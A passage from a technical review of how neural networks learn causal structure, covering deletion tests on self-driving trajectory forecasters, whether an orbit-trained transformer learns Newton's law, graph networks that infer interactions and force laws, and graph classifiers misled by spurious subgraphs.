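Evidence of this kind probably explains only part of the measured sensitivity. Deleting non-causal agents raised the average error by only 2% to 8%, less than would be expected if they carried much useful information. For SceneTransformer, deleting stationary agents lowered the error slightly. The networks also received detailed maps and traffic signals, so inferring the road from other cars was largely unnecessary. Roelofs and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the networks did infer it this way, because some forecasts did not follow the road layout once those cars were deleted.

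Relying on such evidence can also lead to wrong forecasts when the pattern breaks. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) describes two cars that move almost identically until they reach a junction, where one is about to turn left. A forecaster that has relied on their similarity may predict that both will go straight on, and a self-driving car that acts on the forecast could collide with the one that turns.

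### Empty roads and doubtful labels

A network trained on busy streets may never have seen a scene with 87% of its road users missing, so its errors on the edited scenes could reflect unfamiliarity rather than reliance on particular agents. Sensitivity grew with the fraction of agents deleted, but this would happen either if the scenes became less familiar or if the network relied a little on every agent, so the pattern does not distinguish between these explanations.

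The labels also depend on judgement. Of the agents labelled causal, 24% were chosen by only one of the five labellers. Counting these doubtful cases as causal makes it less likely that a deleted agent mattered, but it doesn't help with indirect influence. In a queue of five cars, braking by the first can eventually force the last driver to stop, but the labellers had to mark only the car directly in front of that driver.

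Removing one agent at a time can also miss agents that affect the driver. If two pedestrians block the road, the driver still has to wait when either one is removed. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) therefore adds each object to an otherwise empty scene, which shows that either pedestrian is enough to stop the car. However, this method misses an agent that affects the driver only by making someone else move.

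Human labellers can recognize that both pedestrians matter, which is one reason Roelofs and colleagues preferred them to an automatic rule. But their benchmark still relies on judgements about individual agents when it deletes a whole group. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) tested this combination in a simulated crowd. When more than two neighbours who were each non-causal on their own were removed together, the simulated pedestrian often took a different path. Some of the benchmark's recorded paths may therefore be wrong for the scenes with agents deleted, and a changed forecast may be right.

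### More data and random deletions in training

Training on more scenes reduced the sensitivity. When Roelofs and colleagues increased MultiPath++'s training data from 10% to 100% of the dataset, its error fell from 1.22 to 0.90 metres, and the per-scene change after deleting non-causal agents fell from 37% to 25% of that error. But a network trained well past the point where its validation error started to rise became more sensitive, and in one emptied scene its main forecast showed the vehicle slowing down for no reason.

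They also randomly deleted agents during training. The network then trains on many scenes where some agents are missing but the target's path is unchanged, so its predictions should depend less on those agents. Deleting random agents reduced the sensitivity from 25.1% to 22.0% but raised the error from 0.90 to 0.95 metres. Deleting only stationary agents reduced the sensitivity to 22.3% and lowered the error to 0.82 metres. The second method needs no human labels, and its lower error probably comes from deleting fewer agents that affect the target.

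In a separate experiment, the researchers used the labels to delete only non-causal agents during training. The error fell from 0.395 to 0.373 metres, but the relative sensitivity fell only from 38% to 37%.

These experiments do not show whether the unfamiliarity of empty scenes is the cause. In the experiments without labels, each eligible agent had a 10% chance of being deleted from a training scene, so the training scenes stayed much fuller than the test scenes. Roelofs and colleagues also tried 50% and 80%, but 10% worked best.

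### Simulated crowds with known effects

A simulator can show the path someone would have taken without a particular neighbour, which real recordings cannot. Rahimi and colleagues used one in which pedestrians walk toward their goals and avoid collisions with people they can see. They reran each scene with one neighbour removed and measured that neighbour's true effect as the average distance between the target pedestrian's two paths. They called a neighbour non-causal if the effect was almost zero. They called a causal neighbour direct if the target saw them at any point, and indirect if they influenced the target only through other people.

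They then gave several forecasters the scene with and without each neighbour, and compared the change in the forecast with the true effect. The typical error in the estimated effect was 0.02 to 0.05 for non-causal neighbours and 0.33 to 0.72 for direct causal ones. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the forecasters are already partly robust to non-causal neighbours, and that their main weakness is underestimating the effects of causal ones, especially indirect ones.

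The contrast is less clear than it looks. A network that ignored everyone would have an error near zero for non-causal neighbours and a large error for causal ones. Removing a single non-causal neighbour also produced errors equal to 8% to 18% of the networks' average forecasting error. A typical simulated scene had 13 people, of whom about one was non-causal and eight were direct causes. In the Waymo scenes, 87% of agents were non-causal, so small mistaken responses had many more chances to add up there.

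The evidence on indirect influence is also modest. Errors for indirect neighbours were 0% to 19% larger than for direct ones, depending on the network. Indirect neighbours were rare in the training data, at about one in every two scenes, which may partly explain the difference.

Forecast accuracy did not reliably indicate how accurately a model estimated neighbours' effects. The most accurate forecaster had the largest errors for both kinds of causal neighbour. The model with the smallest errors for causal neighbours had the largest errors for non-causal ones, which suggests that some networks respond more to all neighbours.

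Rahimi and colleagues added a training task based on the simulated effects to improve the estimates. The task required that removing a neighbour with a large effect change the network's internal summary of the scene more than removing one with a small effect. Training with this task reduced the errors in the estimated effects and made forecasts more accurate in denser simulated crowds.

They also combined the simulated task with ordinary training on recordings of real pedestrians. With 25% of the recordings, the network had an average error of 0.516 metres, about the same as the 0.517 that the original network reached with all of them. The original network's error with 25% of the recordings was 0.539 metres, so this large saving in data corresponds to only a small gain in accuracy.

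### Retests of newer models

Two later studies applied the Waymo labels to MTR, a newer transformer. Ahmadi and colleagues found a per-scene change of 21.5% after deleting the non-causal agents. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, found 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, a related network. Since both studies tested MTR, the result must depend considerably on how researchers train and evaluate the model.

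Jost and colleagues also deleted the causal agents, which changed the error by 61.7% for MTR and 72.7% for EDA. These changes were four to five times as large as those from deleting the much larger non-causal group. In the original benchmark, the two deletions had nearly equal effects.

Results for individual agents were less encouraging. Jost and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution to accuracy over different combinations of the other agents. A positive value means that including the agent improves the forecast. They trained QEANet, another forecaster, five times from different random starting points. Agreement among the five versions about which agents were helpful was hardly better than chance. For MTR, the causal agents were only slightly more likely than others to be helpful.

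This is consistent with the deletion results, because a forecast can depend heavily on an agent without becoming more accurate. It is evidence against the idea that training reliably finds one stable set of causes in each scene, although many agents' contributions may be so close to zero that their sign is mostly noise.

The claim that many agents make forecasts worse also calls for caution. When Jost and colleagues kept only the helpful agents, QEANet's error fell from 1.05 to 0.96 metres. But they had used the true path to identify those agents, so some improvement was likely even if the agents' contributions were random. MTR's error fell by less than 1% with only the helpful agents, but rose by 28% with all the neighbours deleted.

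Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, made the test harder by holding out the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal agents and deleting those agents. Four transformers, including Wayformer and MTR, had 23% to 35% higher average error on these scenes than on ordinary ones. Average error was also 6% higher for a baseline that never sees other agents, which must be due to the scenes themselves. Error at the end of the path was 12% higher for the baseline and 21% to 27% higher for the transformers, so up to about half of the transformers' increase may come from harder scenes. Testing the same crowded scenes without deleting any agents would show how much the deletion adds.

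### Less sensitivity at a price

A forecaster can pass the deletion test by ignoring all other road users, as Ahmadi and colleagues point out when evaluating their own network. Their network estimates which road users affect which others and blocks information from those it estimates have no effect. With 4% of the possible connections open, its per-scene change was 9.9%, but its error was 15% higher than MTR's. With 20% open, the change was 16.0% and the error was 7% higher than MTR's. The connections it selected matched the human labels only loosely.

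Jost and colleagues tried a filter that limits how much information about neighbours reaches the forecast. It reduced the response to non-causal agents by 9% for MTR and 13% for EDA, but it also reduced the response to causal agents by 6% and 10%. Most of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker response to all agents. Accuracy improved slightly, so the weaker response did no harm overall, but they acknowledge that the filter did not help the networks tell causal agents from non-causal ones.

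The problem also affects networks that control a vehicle. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) randomly removed surrounding vehicles from simulated drives. Fewer vehicles should make driving easier, but the networks left the road more often and made less progress toward their goals. The effect was smaller for networks trained on more data. Removing cars can also remove useful information, such as evidence that a lane is closed, but that cannot excuse every failure in this test, because leaving the road is a mistake whatever other cars do.

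## Whether models of moving bodies recover the forces between them

Physicists can write down the exact rules by which planets, springs and electric charges affect each other, which nobody can do for drivers. Experimenters can therefore use these systems to test whether a network has learned how bodies affect each other, as well as which ones do. A transformer trained on millions of orbits predicted them almost perfectly but showed no sign of having learned the law of gravitation. Graph networks, by contrast, have yielded several correct force laws, including the law of gravitation.

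### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets that orbit a star and do not affect one another. They turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 positions, rounding every coordinate to one of 7,000 bins, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. Predicting that each planet stays where it was gives an error about 6,000 times as large.

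A network could make these forecasts in at least two ways. It could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, using the orbit shape that Johannes Kepler discovered. Or it could calculate the star's pull from Isaac Newton's law,

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

and work out how that pull bends the planet's path. Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. On an undisturbed orbit, both methods give the same forecast, so accuracy does not show which one a network uses. They would disagree after an intervention. If something knocked the planet off course, the force law would still give the right path from its new position and velocity, but an ellipse fitted to positions from before the collision would be wrong.

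### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues did not simulate such a collision. They developed a test called the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network extrapolates from a few examples. It requires a candidate description of the system's state, the numbers that determine its future. For a planet and its star, these are their relative position, relative velocity and masses, six numbers in all. The test has five steps:

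1. Invent a task whose answer depends only on the state. For orbits, the researchers used random weighted sums of the six numbers.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 examples of the task.
3. Record the copy's answers for a set of new inputs.
4. Repeat this for 100 tasks, starting from a fresh copy each time.
5. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the answers are across the 100 copies. Compare the result with that of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state.

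A hundred examples are consistent with many different answers on new cases, so the network's answers to those cases show which inputs it treats as alike. A network that extrapolated from the Newtonian state would group inputs as the oracle does. This network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

The comparison somewhat favours the oracle, which receives the planet's mass. The transformer cannot work out the mass from the planet's positions, because light and heavy planets follow practically the same orbit around a much heavier star. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, both circling their common centre of mass. The bodies' distances from that centre give the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total. The transformer still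 did poorly, so the missing mass does not explain the failure.

A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on moves in the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. The probe gave two scores, for which 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The first measures whether a network treats identical boards alike, and the second whether it tells different boards apart. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both were then trained to judge which player had more pieces, the transformer already trained on the game was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

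The Othello networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. One would expect this, because training on moves alone rewards a network only for the distinctions that help predict the next move.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested directly whether the orbit transformer had learned the law of gravity. They fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 new systems with one planet each. To compensate for the unknown masses, they also gave it two correct force values from each of 1,000 test systems. Only the distance changes within a system, so a network that had learned that the force falls with the square of the distance could calculate the other values from one.

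They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the transformer's predictions. Five random samples of test cases gave five different formulas, among them

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas did not include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when it was run on the predictions of an oracle, which predicted each case by averaging the two training cases whose true states were most similar to it.

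The formulas probably vary between samples because no short formula fits the transformer's predictions well, so small differences in the sample change which formula fits best. Vafa and colleagues describe the transformer as behaving as if it had a different law for each sample, but the samples came from one set of predictions by one network and did not differ systematically. The variation is still evidence against the network having learned Newton's law, but it does not show that the network switches between laws.

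Three language models from 2025 also mostly failed to predict the forces when given the positions and ten force values per system. The prompt did not label the values as forces, and newer models have since replaced these three.

### Tokens, noise and context length

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked whether the failure came from the way the transformer received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn which bins are next to each other. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. Without a good map of space, a network cannot accurately calculate distances or forces.

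Experiments on simple waves showed how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training positions D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Exact coordinates avoid this problem, but small errors then build up as the network forecasts from its own forecasts, and the predicted planet may fall into the star or fly off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely corrected this. With well-chosen noise, exact coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every amount of data tested. Without noise they could do worse, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

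Better forecasts did not lead to Newton's law, however. The decisive change was to the context, the number of past positions the network can see. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape of the ellipse in the network's activations:

| Past positions available | Force, R² | Shape of the orbit, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

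They conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model and a long one produces a Keplerian model. The long context also gave more accurate forecasts. If each recorded position has an error of typical size σ, extending a straight line through the last two positions gives an error of about 2.2σ, while fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the ellipse.

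The force result follows largely from the design of the experiment. For short time steps of length Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions can get the first two terms by arithmetic, so it only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. By the same formula, the horizontal and vertical parts of the acceleration are approximately weighted sums of three positions. A linear probe could therefore find them in any accurate network whose activations contain those positions, however the network made its forecast. The probe for the total strength of the force is better evidence, because the strength is not a weighted sum of positions.

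The repair would not work unchanged on the original data. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same gravitational strength, so a planet's position determines its acceleration. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the stars' masses vary tenfold, and a network cannot infer how strongly a star pulls from two positions; it would need at least a third. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

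Transformers can sometimes learn a standard physical method without such a restriction. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a study in which transformers trained on oscillators internally computed the matrix exponential, the usual tool for advancing a linear system by one time step. The study's criteria for identifying the method included two causal and two correlational tests, which provide stronger evidence than linear probes alone.

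### Inferring which particles interact

Graph networks start with a description of the system closer to Newton's, with each body as a node and each possible interaction as an edge. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) used this structure to infer an unknown interaction graph without examples of correct graphs. Its model, NRI, has two parts that are trained together.

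The encoder takes the recorded paths of all the objects and gives each pair a probability for every edge type. With two types, one might come to mean "joined by a spring" and the other "not joined". The encoder passes messages twice so that the probabilities for one pair can depend on the other objects, since two particles may move together because each is attached to a third.

The decoder predicts how the objects will move, given their current state and a graph sampled from the encoder's probabilities. A separate small network for each edge type computes the message from one object to another. The decoder adds up the messages each object receives and uses the sum to predict the change in that object's position and velocity. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty for edge probabilities that depart from a prior. The prior can favour sparse graphs by giving "no edge" a higher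 probability.

A decoder can predict a single time step well by assuming that each body moves at constant velocity. Kipf and colleagues therefore trained theirs to predict ten steps in a row from its own output, so that ignoring the interactions would cause large errors.

"Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems" tests its model, NRI, on particles joined by springs, charged particles that attract or repel each other, and Kuramoto oscillators, which pull one another toward a common rhythm. Each pair of objects had one of two relationships with equal probability, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of edges each method classified correctly. The supervised encoder was trained with the correct graphs as labels.

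| Method | Springs, 5 objects | Charges, 5 | Oscillators, 5 | Springs, 10 | Charges, 10 | Oscillators, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of paths | 52.4 | 55.8 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 59.3 |
| Correlation of LSTM states | 52.7 | 54.2 | 54.4 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| NRI | 99.9 | 82.1 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 70.8 | 75.7 |
| Supervised encoder | 99.9 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 97.1 |

The LSTM's near-chance results are weak evidence of what LSTM forecasters can learn, because that LSTM read each object's path separately and so could not learn how one object affects another. Kipf and colleagues then correlated its final memory states between objects. They also trained a joint LSTM on all the objects at once but used it only to compare forecasts. Holding the joint LSTM's inputs at fixed values might have revealed a graph of which objects affect which.

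The joint LSTM's forecasts show that short-term accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy further ahead. On springs, its error was only a third larger than NRI's one step ahead, but 33 times as large 20 steps ahead. On the oscillators, its error was about one-fortieth of NRI's one step ahead, but larger than NRI's after 20 steps.

A model can also forecast well with a partly wrong graph. With five charged particles, NRI forecast nearly as well as a decoder that received the true graph, despite misclassifying more than a sixth of the edges. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant particles barely affect each other, so a wrong edge between them has little effect on the forecast.

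In recordings of a person walking, one of NRI's edge types mostly connected a hand to other extremities, especially the opposite hand. The walking rhythm moves both hands, and neither pushes the other. Such an edge is useful for prediction, but it reflects a shared cause, like the false arrow between two rivers fed by the same rain.

### Larger systems and hidden causes

Later tests confirm that NRI performs worse as systems grow. *Machine learning the interaction network in coupled dynamical systems* (2023) reports good results on springs and oscillators but worse ones with many particles. In *GraIP* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, the AUROC for charged particles fell from about 0.91 with five objects to about 0.80 with ten. Replacing the learned decoder with the true simulator reduced the AUROC to little better than chance. Kipf and colleagues had found the same and attributed it to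 unstable gradients in the charged-particle simulation.

Newer models with built-in graphs do better on some large systems. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.96 on simulated brain scans with 5 to 50 regions. *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions* (2026) compares learned connections and response functions with the true ones in simulated groups of 1,000 neurons. For one neuron type, the true function was −2x + tanh(x) and the learned one was −1.992x + tanh(x). The model's predictions remained almost perfect over 400 steps in tests with changed connections. Such tests are closer to an intervention than tests on more data of the same kind.

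These models are designed to infer graphs, so their success does not show that an ordinary forecaster would find the same interactions. In most of the simulations, the model also observes every body. *Amortized Causal Discovery* (Löwe, Madras and colleagues, 2020) extends the encoder–decoder approach to hidden confounders and reports that it can perform well with them. The paper trains one model on many systems that have different graphs but share the same dynamics, meaning that a cause acts on its effect in the same way in all of them.

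Shared dynamics can supply information that a single record lacks. Suppose that in a large collection of river systems, every real link adds one unit of flow downstream for each unit upstream. An apparent link with a slope of 0.5, like the one between the two rivers fed by unrecorded rain, would then look suspicious. *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021), a survey of causal discovery, concludes from the method's performance that the method does not assume there are no hidden confounders. But good results in simulations do not guarantee good results on real systems, and they would carry over only if the real systems share dynamics as the simulated ones do.

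### Force laws in a network's messages

Knowing that two bodies interact does not tell us the force between them. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, looked for that force in a graph network's messages. They simulated four or eight particles under various forces and trained the network to predict each particle's acceleration. An edge function computes a message for every pair, the network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a node function turns the sum into an acceleration. This mirrors Newtonian mechanics, where a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass.

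In the standard network, each message contained 100 numbers. Cranmer and colleagues took the two or three that varied most, as many as there were spatial dimensions, and tested whether they were weighted sums of the true force components. They also trained versions that limited the messages in different ways. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) later repeated the experiment with four forces in two dimensions and used symbolic regression to look for the correct formula in two message components per force.

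| Messages | Match with the true force, R² (Cranmer and colleagues) | Correct formulas out of 8 (Tan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no limit | 0.00–0.04 | 4 |
| As many numbers as dimensions | 0.95–1.00 | 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on their size | 0.00 for charges, 0.98–1.00 otherwise | 6 |
| 100 numbers, pushed toward random noise | 0.19–0.88 | 4 |
| 100 numbers, gradually pruned | – | 8 |

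The first two versions predicted about equally well. In the repeat, the standard network had slightly lower error for charges and inverse-square forces, and the narrow network had lower error for springs. Prediction accuracy therefore gave little indication of whether the force would be readable.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that the true force is f and that each message has two components, which the node function adds together. Messages of the form

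(f/2 + h, f/2 − h)

give the right total for any function h, because h cancels. If h is unrelated to f and typically 2.5 times as large, the first component matches the force with an R² of only about 0.04. A message with one component leaves no room for h. The force may therefore be present in the standard network too, in a combination of components that the test did not try. As with the weight-matrix readout of Mamba, a failed readout is not proof that the network failed to learn.

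Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to find the right message size without knowing the system's number of dimensions in advance. But they describe pruning until the message size matches that number, so deciding when to stop still seems to require knowing it.

The successful formulas for gravity-like forces also omit the mass of the body being pulled. That mass cancels out of the body's acceleration, so the network can predict the acceleration perfectly without it. The messages then represent the acceleration each neighbour causes, and recovering the force requires an assumption about mass.

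In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in total. The network is built to compute one interaction for each of the 465 pairs, apply it to the two bodies with opposite signs, and divide the total on each body by a learned number that serves as its mass. Symbolic regression on the learned interaction gave Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers then refitted the masses using that formula, and the new values matched the true ones almost perfectly.

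### What the pairwise structure contributes

Vafa and colleagues contrast this result with their own and suggest that built-in physical assumptions are a promising remedy. But the two experiments differ in much more than architecture, so comparing them cannot show how much the graph contributed to Lemos and colleagues' success. Lemos and colleagues trained on accelerations, which already give the total force on each body per unit of mass, so the network only had to divide that total among the pairs. The transformer received rounded positions and had to work out the acceleration itself. The solar system data also contain forces between planets and moons, while the simulated planets responded only to their star. Lemos and colleagues looked for the law inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues looked for it in predictions after fine-tuning.

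There is still good reason to expect pairwise structure to help. Suppose a body's acceleration is a sum of one term per neighbour, and a network of the same form predicts it correctly for every arrangement of the bodies. Moving one neighbour while the others stay still changes only that neighbour's term, so the network's term must change exactly as the true one does. The network's terms can therefore differ from the true ones only by parts that depend on the receiving body alone. The assumed form makes the interactions identifiable from observations, provided the data cover enough arrangements and no important body is missing.

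The same assumption can mislead when it is wrong. If a third body changes how two others interact, a pairwise network has to spread that effect over separate pairs, and symbolic regression may turn the result into a simple but incorrect formula. Effects were not additive for the simulated pedestrians who changed course only when several neighbours disappeared together.

A formula extracted from a network can be useful even when nobody knows the true law. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network on a simulation of dark matter to predict how much extra matter surrounds each clump, leaving out the 20% of clumps with the densest surroundings. On the training data, the network's average error was 0.063, compared with 0.081 for the formula extracted from it. On the excluded clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089. The formula may do better there simply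 because it is less flexible, which limits how wrong its predictions can be outside the training range.

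## Graph classifiers trained with a misleading subgraph

Besides predicting how each body in a system moves, graph networks can assign one label to a whole graph, such as whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating. Often only a small part of the graph determines the label. For example, a group of atoms may make a molecule active, while the larger frame that carries the group correlates with activity only because of which molecules chemists chose to test. To find out which part a network uses, experimenters build graphs from known pieces, train the network on graphs in which an irrelevant piece correlates with the label, and then test it on graphs in which that correlation has changed.

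### From a graph to one label

Each node starts with a list of features, such as the type of atom. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, give a common form of the rule that updates this list in each round:

new hᵢ = σ(W₁ hᵢ + W₂ Σ hⱼ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list for node i, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights W₁, W₂ and b. After three rounds, a node's list can reflect anything up to three steps away. The network then adds up or averages the lists of all nodes, and a final layer turns the result into a score for each class. Adding or averaging the lists mixes every part of the graph together, so the network can learn which part matters only through training.

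### A motif, a base and a label

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, describe such data with a structural causal model:

Y = f(C)

G = C joined to S

Each graph G consists of a causal part C and a remainder S, and has a label Y. C and S are correlated, either because C affects S or because they have a common cause, but once C is known, S contains no further information about Y. The network receives G and Y, but no indication of which part of G is C.

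The Spurious-Motif test has three classes. A small motif determines each graph's label: a cycle, a house (a square with a triangular roof) or a crane. The motif is attached to a larger base, which is a tree, a ladder or a wheel. In the training graphs, each motif appears with its one matching base with probability b and with each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. At b = 1/3, the base contains no information about the label. In the test graphs, motifs and bases combine at random.

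At b = 0.9, a classifier that used only the base would be right 90% of the time in training and 33% in testing. One that used only the motif would always be right. Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own training settings in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2022). The table shows the test accuracy of ordinary networks in both studies.

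| Probability of the matching base, b | Wu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 43.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | – |
| 0.6 | – | 55.5% |
| 0.7 | 38.9% | – |
| 0.9 | 33.6% | 49.6% |

Accuracy falls as the bias grows, and at b = 0.9 the network trained by Wu and colleagues does no better than guessing. But accuracy is already low at b = 1/3, where there is no misleading correlation to learn. The test graphs are also much larger than the training graphs, with an average of 89 nodes compared with 25. The network averages over all nodes, and a five-node house makes up 20% of a typical training graph but only about 6% of a typical test graph.

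Chen and colleagues also trained and tested networks on randomly shuffled data, which removes the shift, and accuracy reached 88.7%. At b = 0.9, accuracy was 39 points lower. It was already about 29 points lower at b = 1/3, so only about 10 points of the drop are due to the bias. The Spurious-Motif results show that ordinary networks use the base, but most of the lost accuracy has another cause, probably the change in size.

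### Why a network uses what it does not need

A forecaster for the two rivers relies on the first river because no better input is available. In Spurious-Motif, by contrast, the motif alone is enough for perfect accuracy, and the training data include every combination of motif and base. In the repeat by Chen and colleagues, most methods reached more than 99% accuracy in training, which they could not have done using the base alone, so the networks must also have recognized some motifs or memorized individual graphs. Their use of the base therefore results from how they learn, not from missing information.

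Bechler-Speicher and colleagues mathematically analyzed a simpler case, in which the label doesn't depend on the edges. In their main simulation, the label depends only on the sum of the node features, and each pair of nodes has a 50% chance of being connected. The network could ignore the edges by setting W₂ to zero, but it was right 94.5% of the time when trained with them and 97.5% of the time when trained without them.

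To see why, take a network with one linear layer. Its score for a graph is

w₁ · Σ xᵢ + w₂ · Σ dᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ are the features of node i and dᵢ is its number of neighbours. If every node in the training graphs has r neighbours, the score equals (w₁ + r w₂) · Σ xᵢ. Many pairs of w₁ and w₂ give the same total and therefore the same predictions. Gradient descent tends towards the pair with the smallest squared weights, which is w₂ = r w₁.

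With r = 5, for example, the weights w₁ = v and w₂ = 0 give a total of v without using the edges. The weights w₁ = v/26 and w₂ = 5v/26 give the same total, but the sum of their squares is 26 times smaller, so training puts most of the weight on edges that have nothing to do with the label.

This does no harm while all nodes have the same number of neighbours. But if the same network receives a star of 20 nodes, in which a hub connects to the 19 others, the hub's features count 1 + 5 × 19 = 96 times and each outer node's features count 1 + 5 = 6 times, so the hub has 16 times the influence it should have. In an experiment, a network trained on graphs with five neighbours per node correctly classified all graphs with 10 or 15 neighbours per node, but only 76% of stars. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved that even unlimited training data cannot rule out such failures, and that the error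 on the new graphs can be 25% or more.

Edges also reduced accuracy on some real data. On a set of proteins, a standard graph network scored 73.1% and a model without edges scored 74.1%. On a set of enzymes, the scores were 58.2% and 64.2%. When the researchers added edges to even out the number of neighbours, and marked which edges were original, the network's score on the proteins rose to 75.5%, so the original edges probably contained useful information that the network had used badly. On a third set, of chemical compounds, the network scored 76.5% with the original edges, and the model without edges scored 72.8%.

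### When the misleading part predicts better

The label in Spurious-Motif has no noise, so S can never add anything to C. Chen and colleagues distinguish this case from a harder one. Apart from noise, the two are:

S depends on C: Y = f(C), S = g(C, E)

S depends on the label: Y = f(C), S = g(Y, E)

E stands for the environment, the circumstances in which someone collected the data. In the first case, C contains all the information that S has about Y. In the second, S also reflects whatever else influenced Y. For instance, if chemists record active molecules in more detail than inactive ones, the extra detail is an effect of activity and helps predict it.

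In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) study a simple version of the second case. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and each graph contains a causal part, the house, that agrees with the label 80% of the time and a spurious part, the grid, that agrees with it 90% of the time. Their errors are independent. The two disagree with the grid right in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of all graphs, and with the house right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The most accurate classifier therefore follows the grid, so minimizing training error favors the spurious input, as it did with the rivers. If the grid later loses its connection to the label, that classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, while a classifier that follows the house stays at 80%.

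If the grid agreed with the label only 70% of the time, the best classifier would rely on the house. The experiments, which used three classes, show a similar turning point. With the causal part's strength at 0.8, ordinary networks scored 77.3% when the spurious part's strength was 0.6, 75.7% when it was 0.7, and 51.4% when it was 0.9.

### Swapping the rest of the graph

Many researchers have tried to train networks that use only C. This is known as invariant learning, because the relation between C and the label should stay the same when the environment changes. DIR, the method that Wu and colleagues introduced with Spurious-Motif, repeats these steps:

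1. A graph network scores every edge in a batch of training graphs.
2. In each graph, the highest-scoring edges become the estimated causal part and the others the estimated spurious part. For Spurious-Motif, the method keeps 25% of the edges as causal.
3. The method pairs each causal part with spurious parts from other graphs and keeps the label that came with the causal part.
4. A second graph network and two classifiers make one prediction from the causal part and another from the spurious part, then combine them.
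5. For each spurious part s, the method calculates the average loss R(s) over all the causal parts paired with it.
6. Training reduces the mean of R(s) plus λ times its variance, where λ sets the price of uneven losses. The classifier for spurious parts learns separately, so that its training doesn't affect the rest of the network.

DIR's variance term penalizes a network whose accuracy depends on which spurious part it receives. After training, DIR uses only the prediction from the causal part.

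Step 3, which Wu and colleagues call an intervention on S, replaces whichever part of the graph the network currently identifies as S, even if that is the causal part. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the causal part disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the spurious part 15% of the time. If the network has mistaken the spurious part for the causal one, the swap gives each new graph a random causal part, which disagrees with the label half the time. The spurious part still disagrees only 15% of the time, so training on the new graphs makes the network rely on it even more.

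In the original experiments, DIR was 4 to 6 points more accurate than ordinary training on Spurious-Motif, but its accuracy at b = 0.9 was only 39.9%. When the researchers checked DIR's five highest-ranked choices against the true motif, 26% were correct at b = 1/3 and 19% at b = 0.9. They also used validation graphs without the bias to decide when to stop training, and users with real data may not have such graphs.

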